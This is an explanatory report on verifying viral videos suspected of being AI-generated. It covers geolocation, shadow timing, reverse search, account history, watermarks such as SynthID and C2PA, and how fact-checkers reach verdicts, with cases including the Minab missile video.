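Even small earnings can cover the cost of generating a clip. The clearest figures come from the war that began when the United States and Israel started striking Iran on February 28, 2026. BBC Verify found generated videos and satellite images of the conflict that had hundreds of millions of views in total. One video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts. Another, viewed tens of millions of times, showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames.

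X pays some users based on engagement with their posts. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X paid about $8 to $12 per million impressions from verified users. To qualify, an account needs a paid subscription and five million impressions within three months. X doesn't publish its payments, but BuzzInContent's *X to suspend creator revenue for users posting unlabelled AI-generated war videos* reports that accounts with close to 100,000 followers can make hundreds of dollars a month. It also cites a fabricated clip with around 70 million views.

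At Graham's rate, 70 million verified impressions would bring in $560 to $840. The true sum was probably much lower, since many viewers are not verified and views may be spread over many accounts. A faker who spent $5,000 on actors and vehicles would need 500 million verified impressions, at $10 per million, to recover the money. Recovering the cost of a 30-second clip from MAGI-2, about two dollars, would take 200,000.

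X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to exploit the payment scheme. X did not answer BBC Verify's questions, and outsiders cannot check the figure. The company now excludes users from the scheme for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. Money may not be the only motive. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026) reports that one user in Pakistan hacked 31 accounts to spread AI-generated pro-Iran war videos. A viewer who saw the same scene on several of those accounts might have thought that several people had witnessed it.

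The people behind the Australian clips also seem to have been working from abroad to attract an audience. Lee (2026), in *Australian 'immigrants' revealed to be AI creations*, traced a Facebook page called Inside Australia to a user in Sri Lanka. Two users there ran another page, which began in January 2026 and drew millions of views with videos of Muslim women complaining about Australian life. AAP's *AI glitches expose fake videos of Muslims complaining about Australia* notes that the page disclosed its use of AI only to people who clicked "see more". An operator outside Australia would help explain the outdated placards and the wrong Centrelink sign in clips of this kind.

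Still, a financial motive is weak evidence about any single clip, because platforms pay for views of real footage too. If 90% of the accounts posting generated war clips were trying to earn money, and so were 60% of those posting real ones, finding that motive would multiply the odds that a clip was generated by only 1.5. A gain that depends on the scene being false is more informative. For example, a supplement seller gains when a celebrity appears to recommend the product, though the celebrity may never have given that endorsement. AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here's How to Detect It* uses this example and advises viewers to consider whether the celebrity would legitimately promote the supplement.

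### Whose idea of normal

Answering these questions requires knowing what usually happens, and people often know this only for their own surroundings. In October 2025, a six-second clip, supposedly from a security camera, showed a man petting a tiger in an Indian village street and offering it liquor. The caption identified him as Raju Patel, a 52-year-old laborer on his way home from a card game near the Pench Tiger Reserve. Tiger sightings near the reserve are not entirely rare, as the Indian fact-checkers at Alt News noted, but someone in London might have dismissed the clip on the assumption that tigers don't walk through villages.

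Rajneesh Singh, the reserve's deputy director, raised a better objection, that a wild tiger would not have behaved this way with a drunk man. His experience gives this some weight, though he also had the reserve's reputation to protect. Police later sent a legal notice to an Instagram user in Mumbai over the harm the clip had done to the reserve, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Tiger Video Prompts Police Action Over Misinformation* (2025). Alt News had separate reasons to doubt the clip, including a bottle whose neck shrank and grew back.

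The shark in Cape Coral is a similar case. Bull sharks do swim in the residential canals there, though this sounds absurd to most people, and in 2024 a visiting family caught four from a dock. Lead Stories noticed that those sharks appeared much smaller than the one in the video. A local angler would probably have accepted that a shark was there but questioned its size.

Occupational knowledge works in the same way. A motorcyclist knows that many riders keep a helmet camera running for the whole journey, so a crash filmed from the rider's point of view needs no explanation. A nurse may notice that somebody is giving chest compressions with bent elbows, which makes them ineffective. This is good evidence that the emergency is not genuine, but the clip could still be a recording of a drama or a training exercise, because actors also bend their elbows to avoid hurting the person underneath.

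In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff at the human rights organization WITNESS warn that open-source investigation increasingly equates expertise with access to special tools and training. They argue that this undervalues journalists and witnesses on the ground, who are often best placed to judge footage from their own surroundings. The Australian clips support this argument, since people familiar with the country can recognize an outdated slogan without any software.

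Experts can also be limited by their own experience. A nurse who has worked in one country may not recognize another's uniforms or routines, and viral clips tend to show things that even experienced people rarely see. Generated videos may also distort what the public regards as normal. Popular Science's *AI videos of animals could be dangerous. Here’s how to spot them* reports that researchers who studied AI-made wildlife posts found that the posts encouraged mistaken ideas about how animals behave. Someone who has watched hundreds of videos of friendly bears is less likely to be suspicious of the next one. A checker consulting an expert will therefore learn more by asking how often a particular detail occurs in real life than by asking whether the video looks fake.

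## Checking the place, the time and the missing records

People who have never been near a scene can still compare a video of it with maps, satellite images and public records. This is open-source investigation, often shortened to OSINT, and it relies on material that anyone can look up or buy. Its main techniques are geolocation, working out where the camera was, and chronolocation, working out when it was recording. An investigation usually has four steps:

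1. List the fixed features in the clip, such as walls, rooflines, power poles and signs.
2. Match them to maps, street-level photographs and satellite images.
3. Date the clip from shadows, weather, plants and construction work.
4. Search for other footage, news reports and official records of the event.

A generated clip can fail at any step, depending on what its maker started from, and it fails differently from a real clip with a false caption.

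| | Generated from text | Generated from a photograph of the place | Real clip with a false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Matches nowhere, or mixes a landmark with invented surroundings | Matches, at least in the first frame | Matches somewhere else |
| Time of day | Shadows are right only by luck | Shadows fit the hour of the photograph | Shadows fit the true hour |
| Season and construction | Generic | Fit the date of the photograph | Fit the true date |
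| Other footage | None of an invented event, different details of a real one | The same | Older copies may exist |

### Matching the place

Poynter points out that ordinary editing programs can slow a video down and isolate frames. This makes it easier to list what is in view. The checker then looks for features that line up. If a water tower stands directly in front of a school in the picture, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. The checker draws that line on a satellite image, then draws a second line through another pair of features that line up. The camera was where the two lines cross.

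Failing to find the place is weak evidence of a fake, because many real clips show only a field, a kitchen or a stretch of road. Suppose checkers fail to place 40% of real clips and 80% of generated ones. A failed search then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so if a clip had a 20% chance of being generated before the search, it has a 33% chance afterward. A contradiction is much stronger evidence. For example, hardly any real clip shows two towers side by side when they stand at opposite ends of a city.

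A match is good evidence that the place is not invented. If a clip made from text has a one in five chance of getting each of five small details right, it has about a one in 3,000 chance of getting all five right. But a clip made from a photograph gets them all right, so the Evin Prison clip would probably have passed this test. So would a slightly altered real recording. Henk van Ess, who trains open-source investigators, considers such hybrids the hardest fakes to spot. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews, he gives the example of a photograph of an atrocity in which only the badge on a soldier's uniform is false.

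A match between a video and its claimed location is also stronger evidence that the video is real when the place is obscure. Brumfiel (2026) observes in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* that AI videos of the Iran war typically lacked the details of a specific location unless it was well known, such as a major landmark. Generators have learned from many pictures of the Burj Khalifa but few or none of a provincial clinic.

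### Matching the time

Shadows give the time of day. If an upright post of height h casts a shadow of length L on level ground, the sun's elevation α above the horizon is given by tan α = h/L. Elevation depends on place, date and time:

sin α = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude of the place and δ is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead that day. H is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest.

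On February 28, the sun is directly overhead at latitude 8° south. In the town of Minab in southern Iran, at 27° north, solar noon that day comes at about 11:55 local time. A two-meter post there casts a shadow about 1.5 m long at 11:00 and 2.1 m long at 14:00. The shadow's direction is usually more convenient to check than its length, because a checker who has found the place can read the direction off a satellite image without knowing any object's height. The post's shadow points a little over 20 degrees west of north at 11:00 and about 45 degrees east of north at 14:00. Websites such as SunCalc can calculate these figures.

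The sun's position is much better for finding the hour than the date. The sun follows almost the same path over Minab in mid-October as on February 28, and its height at noon changes by only about 0.4 degrees from one day to the next.

When a clip is generated from text, nothing ties its shadows to the compass directions of a real street. If the shadows were equally likely to match any of about eleven hours of daylight, they would match the claimed hour about one time in eleven. A correct shadow is therefore moderate evidence that a clip is real, and weaker evidence if the forger could have started from a photograph taken at the right time of day.

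To date a clip, a checker looks for the earliest and latest it could have been made. It cannot be older than the newest building in it, or newer than its first appearance online. Weather records can contradict a claimed date, for instance if the clip shows a clear sky during a recorded downpour, but a dry street on a dry day is only weak evidence that the date is right.

The upload date is often the easiest detail to check. After floods and mudslides struck Nepal on August 26, 2026, a clip of an elephant hauling a drowning man to safety spread as a scene from the disaster. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that fact-checkers at Fact Crescendo found the clip had been online since August 9. A video of supposed flood victims in the Indian state of Assam also predated the floods, which began around July 19. Its maker had uploaded it on July 3.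 The elephant clip was AI-generated, while the Assam video was a staged performance recorded by a camera, so the upload dates disproved both captions without showing which video was generated.

### The missile video from Minab

On February 28, 2026, missiles hit a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab and the elementary school next to it, killing about 175 people according to Iranian media. On March 8 the Iranian news agency Mehr released a seven-second video of a cruise missile striking a building in the compound.

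There were good reasons to be suspicious of the video. One side in the war had released it eight days late, when generated war footage was widespread. The camera was also pointing at the base when the missile arrived, but smoke was already rising from the area of the school, so people nearby had a reason to film.

Bellingcat, a collective of open-source investigators, was the first to identify where the video was filmed. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes its method. The team compared trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images by hand, which confirmed that the camera faced the school. It then used shadows to estimate the time of day. It checked for signs of AI or other alteration last and found none.

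Other newsrooms made their own comparisons:

- The New York Times matched a worn dirt path and piles of debris to satellite images taken days after the strike, according to its report in The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026).
- The Associated Press matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.
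- The American broadcaster NPR matched the sign at the entrance to a clinic inside the compound, the building that the missile probably hit.

NPR's research also narrows the date. Brumfiel traced the camera's position to a housing development under construction across the street, on land that was an airstrip until 2024. The clinic opened in 2025, so a view of it and its sign from that site can hardly be older than that. The view must also predate the satellite images that show the clinic damaged.

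This evidence makes it very unlikely that somebody generated the video from text. It does less to rule out a forger who had a photograph or recording of the site, which an Iranian news agency could easily have obtained. Newsrooms had already published satellite analyses of the damage, so a forger might have known what to show as destroyed. The camera movement is some evidence against an animated photograph. Near the end the camera pans right to the smoke around the school, and a generator working from a still picture would have had to invent whatever came into view. But someone could still have added a missile to a genuine recording of the burning compound, and every fixed feature would have matched.

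Later in March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* places one camera about 2.5 km from the base, probably at an electric substation, and the other about 2 km southeast of the school. The investigators joined frames from the second video into a rough panorama and matched the buildings along it. That video shows three missile impacts, one of which also appears in Mehr's video from another direction.

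A forger would have had to make the two videos consistent with each other, with the town and with the damage visible from space. Both videos came from the Iranian state, so the independent satellite images are a better reason to trust them than their agreement with each other.

The second video had added captions and pauses, and Bellingcat found two places where frames seemed to be out of order. These probably came from ordinary editing, but a viewer looking for visual flaws might have mistaken them for AI generation errors.

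People first reported the strikes on social media just after 11:30, but the shadows in Mehr's video date it to between 13:30 and 14:30. A checker who assumed there was only one attack would have thought the video was filmed at least two hours after it, and might have rejected the video. The more distant of the new videos, which shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, dates from between 10:30 and 11:30. Bellingcat concluded that there had been at least two waves of strikes and that the first had hit the school. The morning shadows fall west of north and the afternoon ones east of north, so a small measuring error could not have made a morning video look like an afternoon one.

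The fourth explosion in the distant video is in the area of the school, but Bellingcat could not tell whether the missile hit the school or another damaged building about 100 m away. Several specialists recognized the missile in Mehr's video as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war that has them. News reports later said that a preliminary US military investigation had found that an American strike likely hit the school.

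### What a missing second film is worth

For nearly three weeks after Mehr released its video, nobody had published another film of that missile. A skeptic could have cited this as a reason to doubt the video. The strength of that objection depends on how many people could have filmed the event and how likely each was to post the footage.

Suppose n other people were present, and each had a probability p of filming the event and posting a video that the checker would find. One person fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the probability that no second film appears is

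P(no second film | real) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 bystanders and p = 0.05, the chance that a real event lacks a second film is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If 95% of generated clips also lack one, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.077, or about 12, and an initial suspicion of 20% that the clip is generated rises to 76%. With two bystanders, a real event would lack a second film 90% of the time, and the suspicion rises only to 21%.

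The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | Real events with no second film | Chance that the clip is generated, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bystanders, each with a 5% chance of posting | 8% | 76% |
| The same, but the checker finds only half of what people post | 28% | 46% |
| The same, but only a tenth of the posts have appeared so far | 78% | 23% |
| The same, but with a one-in-five chance that nobody can post | 26% | 48% |
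| Two bystanders | 90% | 21% |

The fourth row covers cases where people do not act independently, such as when a power cut, police cordon or internet shutdown stops everyone at once. If the chance of such an obstacle is one in five, a lack of witness footage can never raise the suspicion above 54%, even with a thousand witnesses.

Finding a second film of the event is strong evidence that the clip is real. With 50 bystanders, it lowers the suspicion that the clip is generated from 20% to about 1%. This assumes that forgers rarely make a second angle, which is now easy to do. If 30% of generated clips came with one, finding a second film would lower the suspicion only to about 8%, while finding none would still raise it to 69%. Forged second angles therefore weaken the evidence from finding a second film more than the evidence from finding none.

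The calculation also assumes that the whole event is either real or invented. If the event happened but the clip is generated, as at Evin, the checker has to look for another view of the same moment or compare details between films.

### When silence is informative

Missing news reports and official records raise the same problem as missing footage. Logicians often class arguments from absence as fallacies. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that many are, but look for what makes the exceptions reliable. They start from the work of Sanford Goldberg, whose 2011 essay *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* is named after the everyday form of the argument.

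According to Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, Goldberg calls the property that matters the "coverage reliability" of a person's community. For an argument from silence to produce knowledge when its conclusion is true, Goldberg thinks five conditions are enough:

- There are sources that would report such a thing.
- They would reliably find out about it and report it.
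- Enough time has passed for them to do so.
- There has in fact been no report.
- The person would have come across a report if there had been one.

Of these conditions, sources and reliable coverage determine n and much of p in the calculation, while time and search quality determine how much of what people publish the checker could have seen.

The first condition can fail in a remote valley, because nobody is there to report. The second fails during an internet shutdown, when there may be plenty of witnesses but their reports don't get out. The third fails almost everywhere in the first minutes after an explosion. The checker is responsible for meeting the last condition. Someone who searches only in English for a rescue in rural Nepal would probably miss a report in Nepali.

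Minab shows that missing records can be informative for one claim about an event but not for another. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School*, an investigative journalist recalls scanning Telegram channels on the morning of the attack and learning within an hour that an airstrike had hit the school. A continued lack of reports about a strike on a school would therefore have been informative quite soon. The lack of other footage of the missile was not informative, because outside reporters could not reach the scene and few people were likely to film a missile in its last seconds. The second view appeared only when the Iranian government released it.

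The elephant in Nepal is an intermediate case. Fact Crescendo first noted that no news outlet had reported the rescue. Reporters like such stories, but the disaster had killed at least 616 people and left nearly 2,000 missing, so a real rescue could have gone unreported for days. The earlier upload date was far better evidence that the caption was false.

### The PIF Tower clip

In November 2026 a Houthi attack damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower, an 80-story building in Riyadh's financial district. A video that seemed to show the damage spread on X. One user who posted it wrote that Reuters had reported an attack, and asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the attack was confirmed or the work of AI. The attack was real but the video was AI-generated, so confirming the attack would not have shown that the video was genuine.

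The first steps of an open-source investigation would have helped very little. The tower exists, it is a landmark that a generator could plausibly reproduce, and an attack had just taken place there. Reuters, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had all covered the attack, so the news seemed to support the clip, as it had at Evin.

Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) instead checked whether the established outlets covering the attack had used this video. They had not, and a reverse image search found no well-known media organization distributing it. The case meets most of Goldberg's conditions because the tower is in a capital city, international media were following the story, and at least a day had passed.

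A clip's absence from news coverage is weak evidence that it is AI-generated, because outlets often ignore genuine bystander videos that they can't verify, can't get permission to use or don't need because they already have better pictures. Suppose outlets would have used a real video of this quality half the time and a generated one 2% of the time. The clip's absence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2, enough to raise the probability that it is AI-generated from 20% to 33%.

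The evidence that the clip was AI-generated therefore came mainly from software. Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, gave a 99.4% chance that it contained AI-generated content, and an invisible Google watermark identified it as made or edited with Google's AI. Without the watermark, a careful checker relying on context would have had to leave the question open or look more closely at the damage.

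*Houthi strike hits Riyadh financial district tower; no injuries reported* (Al Amir, 2026) describes broken windows across seven to eight floors and damage to parts of the metal facade, and includes a photograph from the Saudi state news agency. A checker could compare the video with this description and photograph, looking at the number and height of the damaged floors, the side of the building and the pattern of broken glass. Lead Stories' check did not include this comparison. A mismatch would have been strong evidence of a fake, as long as both images came from after the same attack. A match would have been weaker evidence that the video was real, because a forger could have started from the official photograph.

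Lead Stories puts the attack on November 18 and Al Amir puts it on Thursday, November 19. Time zones may explain the difference, since early Thursday morning in Riyadh is still Wednesday in the United States. A checker comparing shadows or upload times would have to establish the local time first, or a genuine video could seem to predate the attack.

A similar case occurred in Riyadh a month earlier. After an attack on October 8 destroyed an airliner at King Khalid International Airport, a fake video spread of a missile blowing the plane apart. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) found that the real photographs showed only the aftermath. The lack of real footage of the impact may have made the fake more attractive, and it meant checkers could not compare the video with the real impact. People also shared an old video of Dubai's airport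 as footage of the Riyadh attack, according to Full Fact's *Old and fake videos shared as Riyadh airport attacks* (2026). Geolocation works well against that kind of deception because the buildings in the video belong to a different airport.

### Less imagery and higher costs

Open-source investigators depend on records that other people collect, and some of these are becoming harder to get. CJR reports that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. Weeks earlier, NPR had used Planet's images to show that several buildings at Minab, including the clinic, had been hit. After April, a checker investigating a similar strike might have had to wait longer for an image or pay another supplier. A longer gap between the last image before a strike and the first one after it makes it harder to tell when the damage occurred.

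Bystander footage has also become scarcer in some wars. Alison Killing, who works on visual investigations at the Financial Times, told CJR that her team had large amounts of material from Syria and Ukraine but dramatically less from Iran and Gaza. She thinks this is partly because those who might commit abuses have learned how dangerous video can be to them. This scarcity weakens the missing-footage argument. If people in a war zone are a tenth as likely to post, p falls from 5% to 0.5%, and finding no other footage from 50 bystanders raises a 20% suspicion only to 23%.

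Satellite images themselves need checking. Early in the Iran war, a Chinese company, MizarVision, published many images that were AI-enhanced or recolored versions of other companies' pictures, according to Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News. In July, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let people create fake satellite views, but quickly withdrew it after journalists and others objected. A forger can therefore circulate a fake satellite image to support a fake video. Checkers can avoid most of this risk by getting images directly from the company that took them.

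Skilled teams can also disagree about real footage. After an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in October 2023, several newsrooms studied the same bystander videos and reached conflicting conclusions about who caused it. Establishing that a video is real and where the camera stood often isn't enough to answer that question. Malachy Browne, who leads visual investigations at the New York Times, told CJR that such work needs the original file, partly because copies can have a different frame rate, and an investigator may then miss a detonation.

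Cost limits who can do this work. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, started out with a laptop, a phone and sometimes a camera, but says investigators now need very expensive software. Emily Tripp, director of the monitoring group Airwars, says a small nonprofit now has to compete with the New York Times' budget for the best satellite images. The BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). At least four news and research organizations examined seven seconds of video from Minab, but most viral clips will never get nearly that much attention.

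## Tracing the clip, and what fact-checkers' verdicts rest on

Most viral clips never get an investigation like the one at Minab, but anyone can spend a few minutes looking for a clip's source. An earlier copy may be longer or sharper, or carry a date that contradicts the caption. It may also lead to the person who first posted the clip, who sometimes has said openly that AI made it.

### Searching for earlier copies

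Reverse image search works on still pictures, so a checker first picks representative frames, ideally at least one from every shot. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that can extract key frames, read a file's metadata, and compare images with a database of known fakes. The checker then searches for each frame and opens the oldest match.

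*From Verification to Amplification* (2026) tested Google's reverse image search on newly identified misleading images over 15 days and collected 34,486 top-ranked results. Fewer than 30% of them were debunks, and many of the others were irrelevant or repeated the false claim. Someone who only counts matches could mistake copies of one fake for separate reports of a real event.

As with the elephant video from Nepal, an older copy can disprove a caption without showing whether the picture is real. Some people shared an image of a huge crowd as the Unite the Kingdom march of May 16, and others said it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on May 2. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the image had been online since at least February, so both captions were false. Separately, an invisible Google watermark showed that the image had been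 made or edited with AI.

Recycled footage is still common enough to make this search worthwhile. ImageWhisperer's *What 392 Fact-Checks Tell Us About This Fortnight's Misinformation* (2026) covers claims that 30 organizations checked in two weeks of early 2026. Of these, 105 involved AI, 66 put real media in a false context, and 45 presented old media as new. A language model sorted the claims into categories, so these figures are rough.

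A newly generated clip may have no original to find, as Dufour and colleagues noted of AI images. David Puente, who leads fact-checking at the Italian online newspaper Open, told Adnkronos in *Fact-Checkers Battle AI-Generated Hoaxes with Fewer Tools, Greater Stakes* (2025) that it is nearly impossible to trace the "patient zero" of an AI image. He contrasted this with videos said to show Russian flags flying over Odesa, Ukraine. Those videos had been filmed in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, so a checker could hope to find the real buildings.

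Fakes that imitate a real recording are easier to check. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* that fact-checkers can often find the authentic video used as the template for a deepfake of a politician, then compare the two.

Failing to find an earlier copy of a clip is weak evidence that the clip is generated, because a witness's new recording has no earlier copy either. Suppose a checker receives 100 clips, of which 20 are generated, 40 are old recordings with new captions and 40 are new recordings. If the search finds earlier copies of only 30 clips, all of them old recordings, then 70 clips remain and the share that are generated rises only from 20% to about 29%.

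*Verifying and questioning images* lists five standard questions about a picture: whether it is the original version, who captured it, where, when and why. The last four assume that somebody captured it, so they have no true answer for a fully generated clip. They are still worth asking whoever posted it, because a person who filmed a scene can usually name the spot and send the original file, while someone trying to deceive has to invent answers. Someone who only reposted the clip won't know the answers either, so the questions work best when put to the earliest account a checker can find that posted it.

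### The record of whoever posted it

That account's history can be informative. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* reports that the earliest version of the image fact-checkers found came from an account that had already shared several fake and edited pictures of Reform UK politicians.

A record like this changes the base rate. If 18 of an account's last 20 clips were generated, a checker has good reason to start with a probability of about 90% that the next one is too, rather than with the average for the whole platform. This estimate applies only if the account made the clip or was the first to post it. A few fakes reposted by mistake are much weaker evidence, and a new account has no record.

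### Leaving the page

The account's page is a poor guide to whether the account is trustworthy, because its owner controls everything on the page. Professional fact-checkers tend to leave a page quickly and search for what others say about the source, a habit called lateral reading.

The term "lateral reading" comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford University. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task was to compare pages about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but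 only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

Many of the historians and students stayed on the page and judged its layout, logo and references. The fact-checkers opened new tabs, searched for the organization's name and soon learned about the split. They read less of each page and reached better conclusions.

The study was small, and the fact-checkers also differed from the others in training, so it does not prove that lateral reading caused their success. It also used organizations that other people had written about, whereas a search for an anonymous video account may find nothing. But the reasoning applies well to video, since a forger has little control over what other people have published.

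Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, turned the same habits into a method for ordinary readers called SIFT:

1. **Stop** before believing or sharing.
2. **Investigate the source**, by looking up who is behind the post.
3. **Find better coverage** of the same claim.
4. **Trace** claims, quotes and media to their original context.

None of these steps requires a viewer to decide whether a picture looks real. An implausible scene can prompt the first step, and the other three then provide evidence. The third step relies on news coverage, so it has the limits of any argument from missing reports.

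### Watermarks and signed metadata

Some generators embed a mark in their output. The most widely used invisible mark is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. One neural network changes the pixels or sound too slightly for a person to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, says that the mark is meant to survive ordinary handling such as compression. In July 2026 it was used to expose a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, even though the image had spread across several platforms as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. McConnell had been in hospital and largely out of public view, so the scenario was plausible enough to attract speculation.

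Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. On October 7, 2026, it opened its detector to everyone as a free website. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the detector recognizes media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. That list does not include ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba or Sand.ai, which make several of the leading video generators.

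The other main system is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. It attaches a signed history, called Content Credentials, to a file:

1. A camera, editing program or generator writes a record of what it did.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. A checker's software uses a matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

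A later program can add its own signed entry, so the credentials can show that somebody took a photograph and then used AI to clean up the background. They can also provide evidence that a clip is real, which SynthID cannot do. A valid camera signature is good evidence that a camera produced the file, although somebody could still have staged the scene or written a false caption.

OpenAI puts both signed metadata and a watermark in its images because they complement each other. The metadata can carry more detail but is easily lost as files move around, while the watermark tends to last longer. OpenAI also runs a public verification page, but it lists only images, audio files and PDFs as supported. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, warns journalists that they can't use the page to check videos.

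| Mark | What it shows if present | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo of a generator | The clip probably came from that tool, though anyone can add a logo | The user paid for a version without one, or another tool made the clip |
| SynthID | A participating company's tool made or edited the file | Another tool made it, or this copy has lost the mark |
| Content Credentials | Which devices or programs signed the file, and what they recorded | Very little, since most copies of real and generated clips have none |
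| AI label on a platform | The uploader or the platform identified AI content | Nobody disclosed or detected it |

Suppose that 30% of generated clips have a readable watermark, and so do 0.3% of real ones because somebody edited them with AI. The likelihood ratio is 100, so if a clip has a 20% chance of being generated, finding a watermark raises that chance to 96%. Finding none lowers it only to 15%. If AI editing becomes common and 3% of real clips carry a watermark, the ratio falls to 10 and a watermarked clip has a 71% chance of being generated. A watermark will become weaker evidence of full generation as more people use AI to sharpen or retouch real footage.

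The position of the mark can help show whether a clip is a lightly retouched real recording. Full Fact's *Fact checks* describes four videos that seemed to show Muslims praying in busy streets lined with UK flags. All four had SynthID in both the picture and the sound. Light retouching is therefore a less likely explanation, because retouching a picture rarely involves creating new sound.

The tools have made mistakes. In *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results In Same Chat*, Schenk (2026) describes uploading real and generated files one after another to Google's chatbot, Gemini. When he asked whether the second file had a watermark, Gemini repeated its answer about the first. Gemini could therefore report a watermark in a real video or miss one in a generated video. Google fixed the fault in July 2026.

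A more troubling problem emerged in October. Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector described as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. They may not have known that an app had used AI on their pictures, but Google then updated the tool, which suggests that it was at least partly at fault. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the detector gives false alarms.

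AI companies' detection tools can also miss fakes made with their own models. Constantin notes that Reuters found in July that Meta's checker missed some fakes from Meta's image models. Schenk sensibly advises fact-checkers to treat a SynthID mark as a very strong indicator that a clip is AI-generated, but not to treat a missing mark as strong evidence that it is real.

### How checkers reach a verdict

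Fact-checkers' published work shows how much they rely on each kind of evidence. *AI-Generated Misinformation* (Cazzamatta and Sarısakaloğlu, 2025) draws on 136 verification articles from 2023 and 2024 and interviews with 13 experts in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. It found that detection methods, debunking strategies, topics, targets and the AI models involved varied notably between the three countries, so one organization's habits may not be typical of the profession. *Decoding Correction Strategies* (Cazzamatta, 2025), a wider study not limited to AI, identified 17 debunking techniques in 3,154 articles from 23 organizations in Europe and Latin America.

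In *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025), Full Fact describes four methods it uses: examining the media itself, using reverse image search, asking whether the scenario is plausible, and looking for inconsistencies. It also consults experts such as Hany Farid. At the time, it did not routinely use AI detectors because it had not found them reliable.

The guide also explains that many verdicts say "likely" or "almost certainly" AI-generated because Full Fact often can't rule out ordinary editing or other digital means. One picture showed four captured Israeli soldiers, one with a rifle that had barrels at both ends. The rifle is excellent evidence that the picture is not an unaltered photograph, but weaker evidence of which software produced it. Fact-checkers can therefore be nearly certain that a scene is false while being less sure that AI made it.

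The study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues provides the numbers. It covers 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned a possible role for AI, and records which kinds of evidence each article used:

| Evidence | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glitches in picture or sound | 68 | 61% |
| Conflicts with a verified reality | 63 | 56% |
| No credible corroboration | 60 | 54% |
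| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 | 42% |
| Watermarks, including written disclaimers | 36 | 32% |
| Statement from the subject or another interested party | 32 | 29% |
| Expert analysis | 19 | 17% |
| Record of the account | 18 | 16% |
| Admission by the account | 11 | 10% |

The average article used just over three of these. Visible and audible flaws were still the most common evidence, although checkers find them less often than they once did, according to the study. Evidence from outside the picture was almost as common. For example, one picture showed Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in US custody, but his clothes were different from those in verified images.

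The table counts how often checkers mentioned each kind of evidence, not how much it contributed to their verdicts. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues consider watermarks the strongest evidence of AI origin, yet watermarks rank fifth. Half of the 36 watermarks were Google's, and only the SynthID detector could find 13 of those.

A statement from the subject can also be stronger evidence than its frequency suggests. In February 2026 people shared a picture of an Easter-style "Eid egg", supposedly from the chocolate maker Cadbury. A retailer or manufacturer has little reason to deny selling a product it really sells, so its denial is good evidence, and much more convincing than a politician's denial of having said something embarrassing.

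Only 33 of the 112 articles stated unequivocally that AI was involved, and another 13 said "almost certainly" or similar. The other 66 used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood. The number of unequivocal verdicts is similar to the number of articles with watermarks, but the study does not report how much the two groups overlap.

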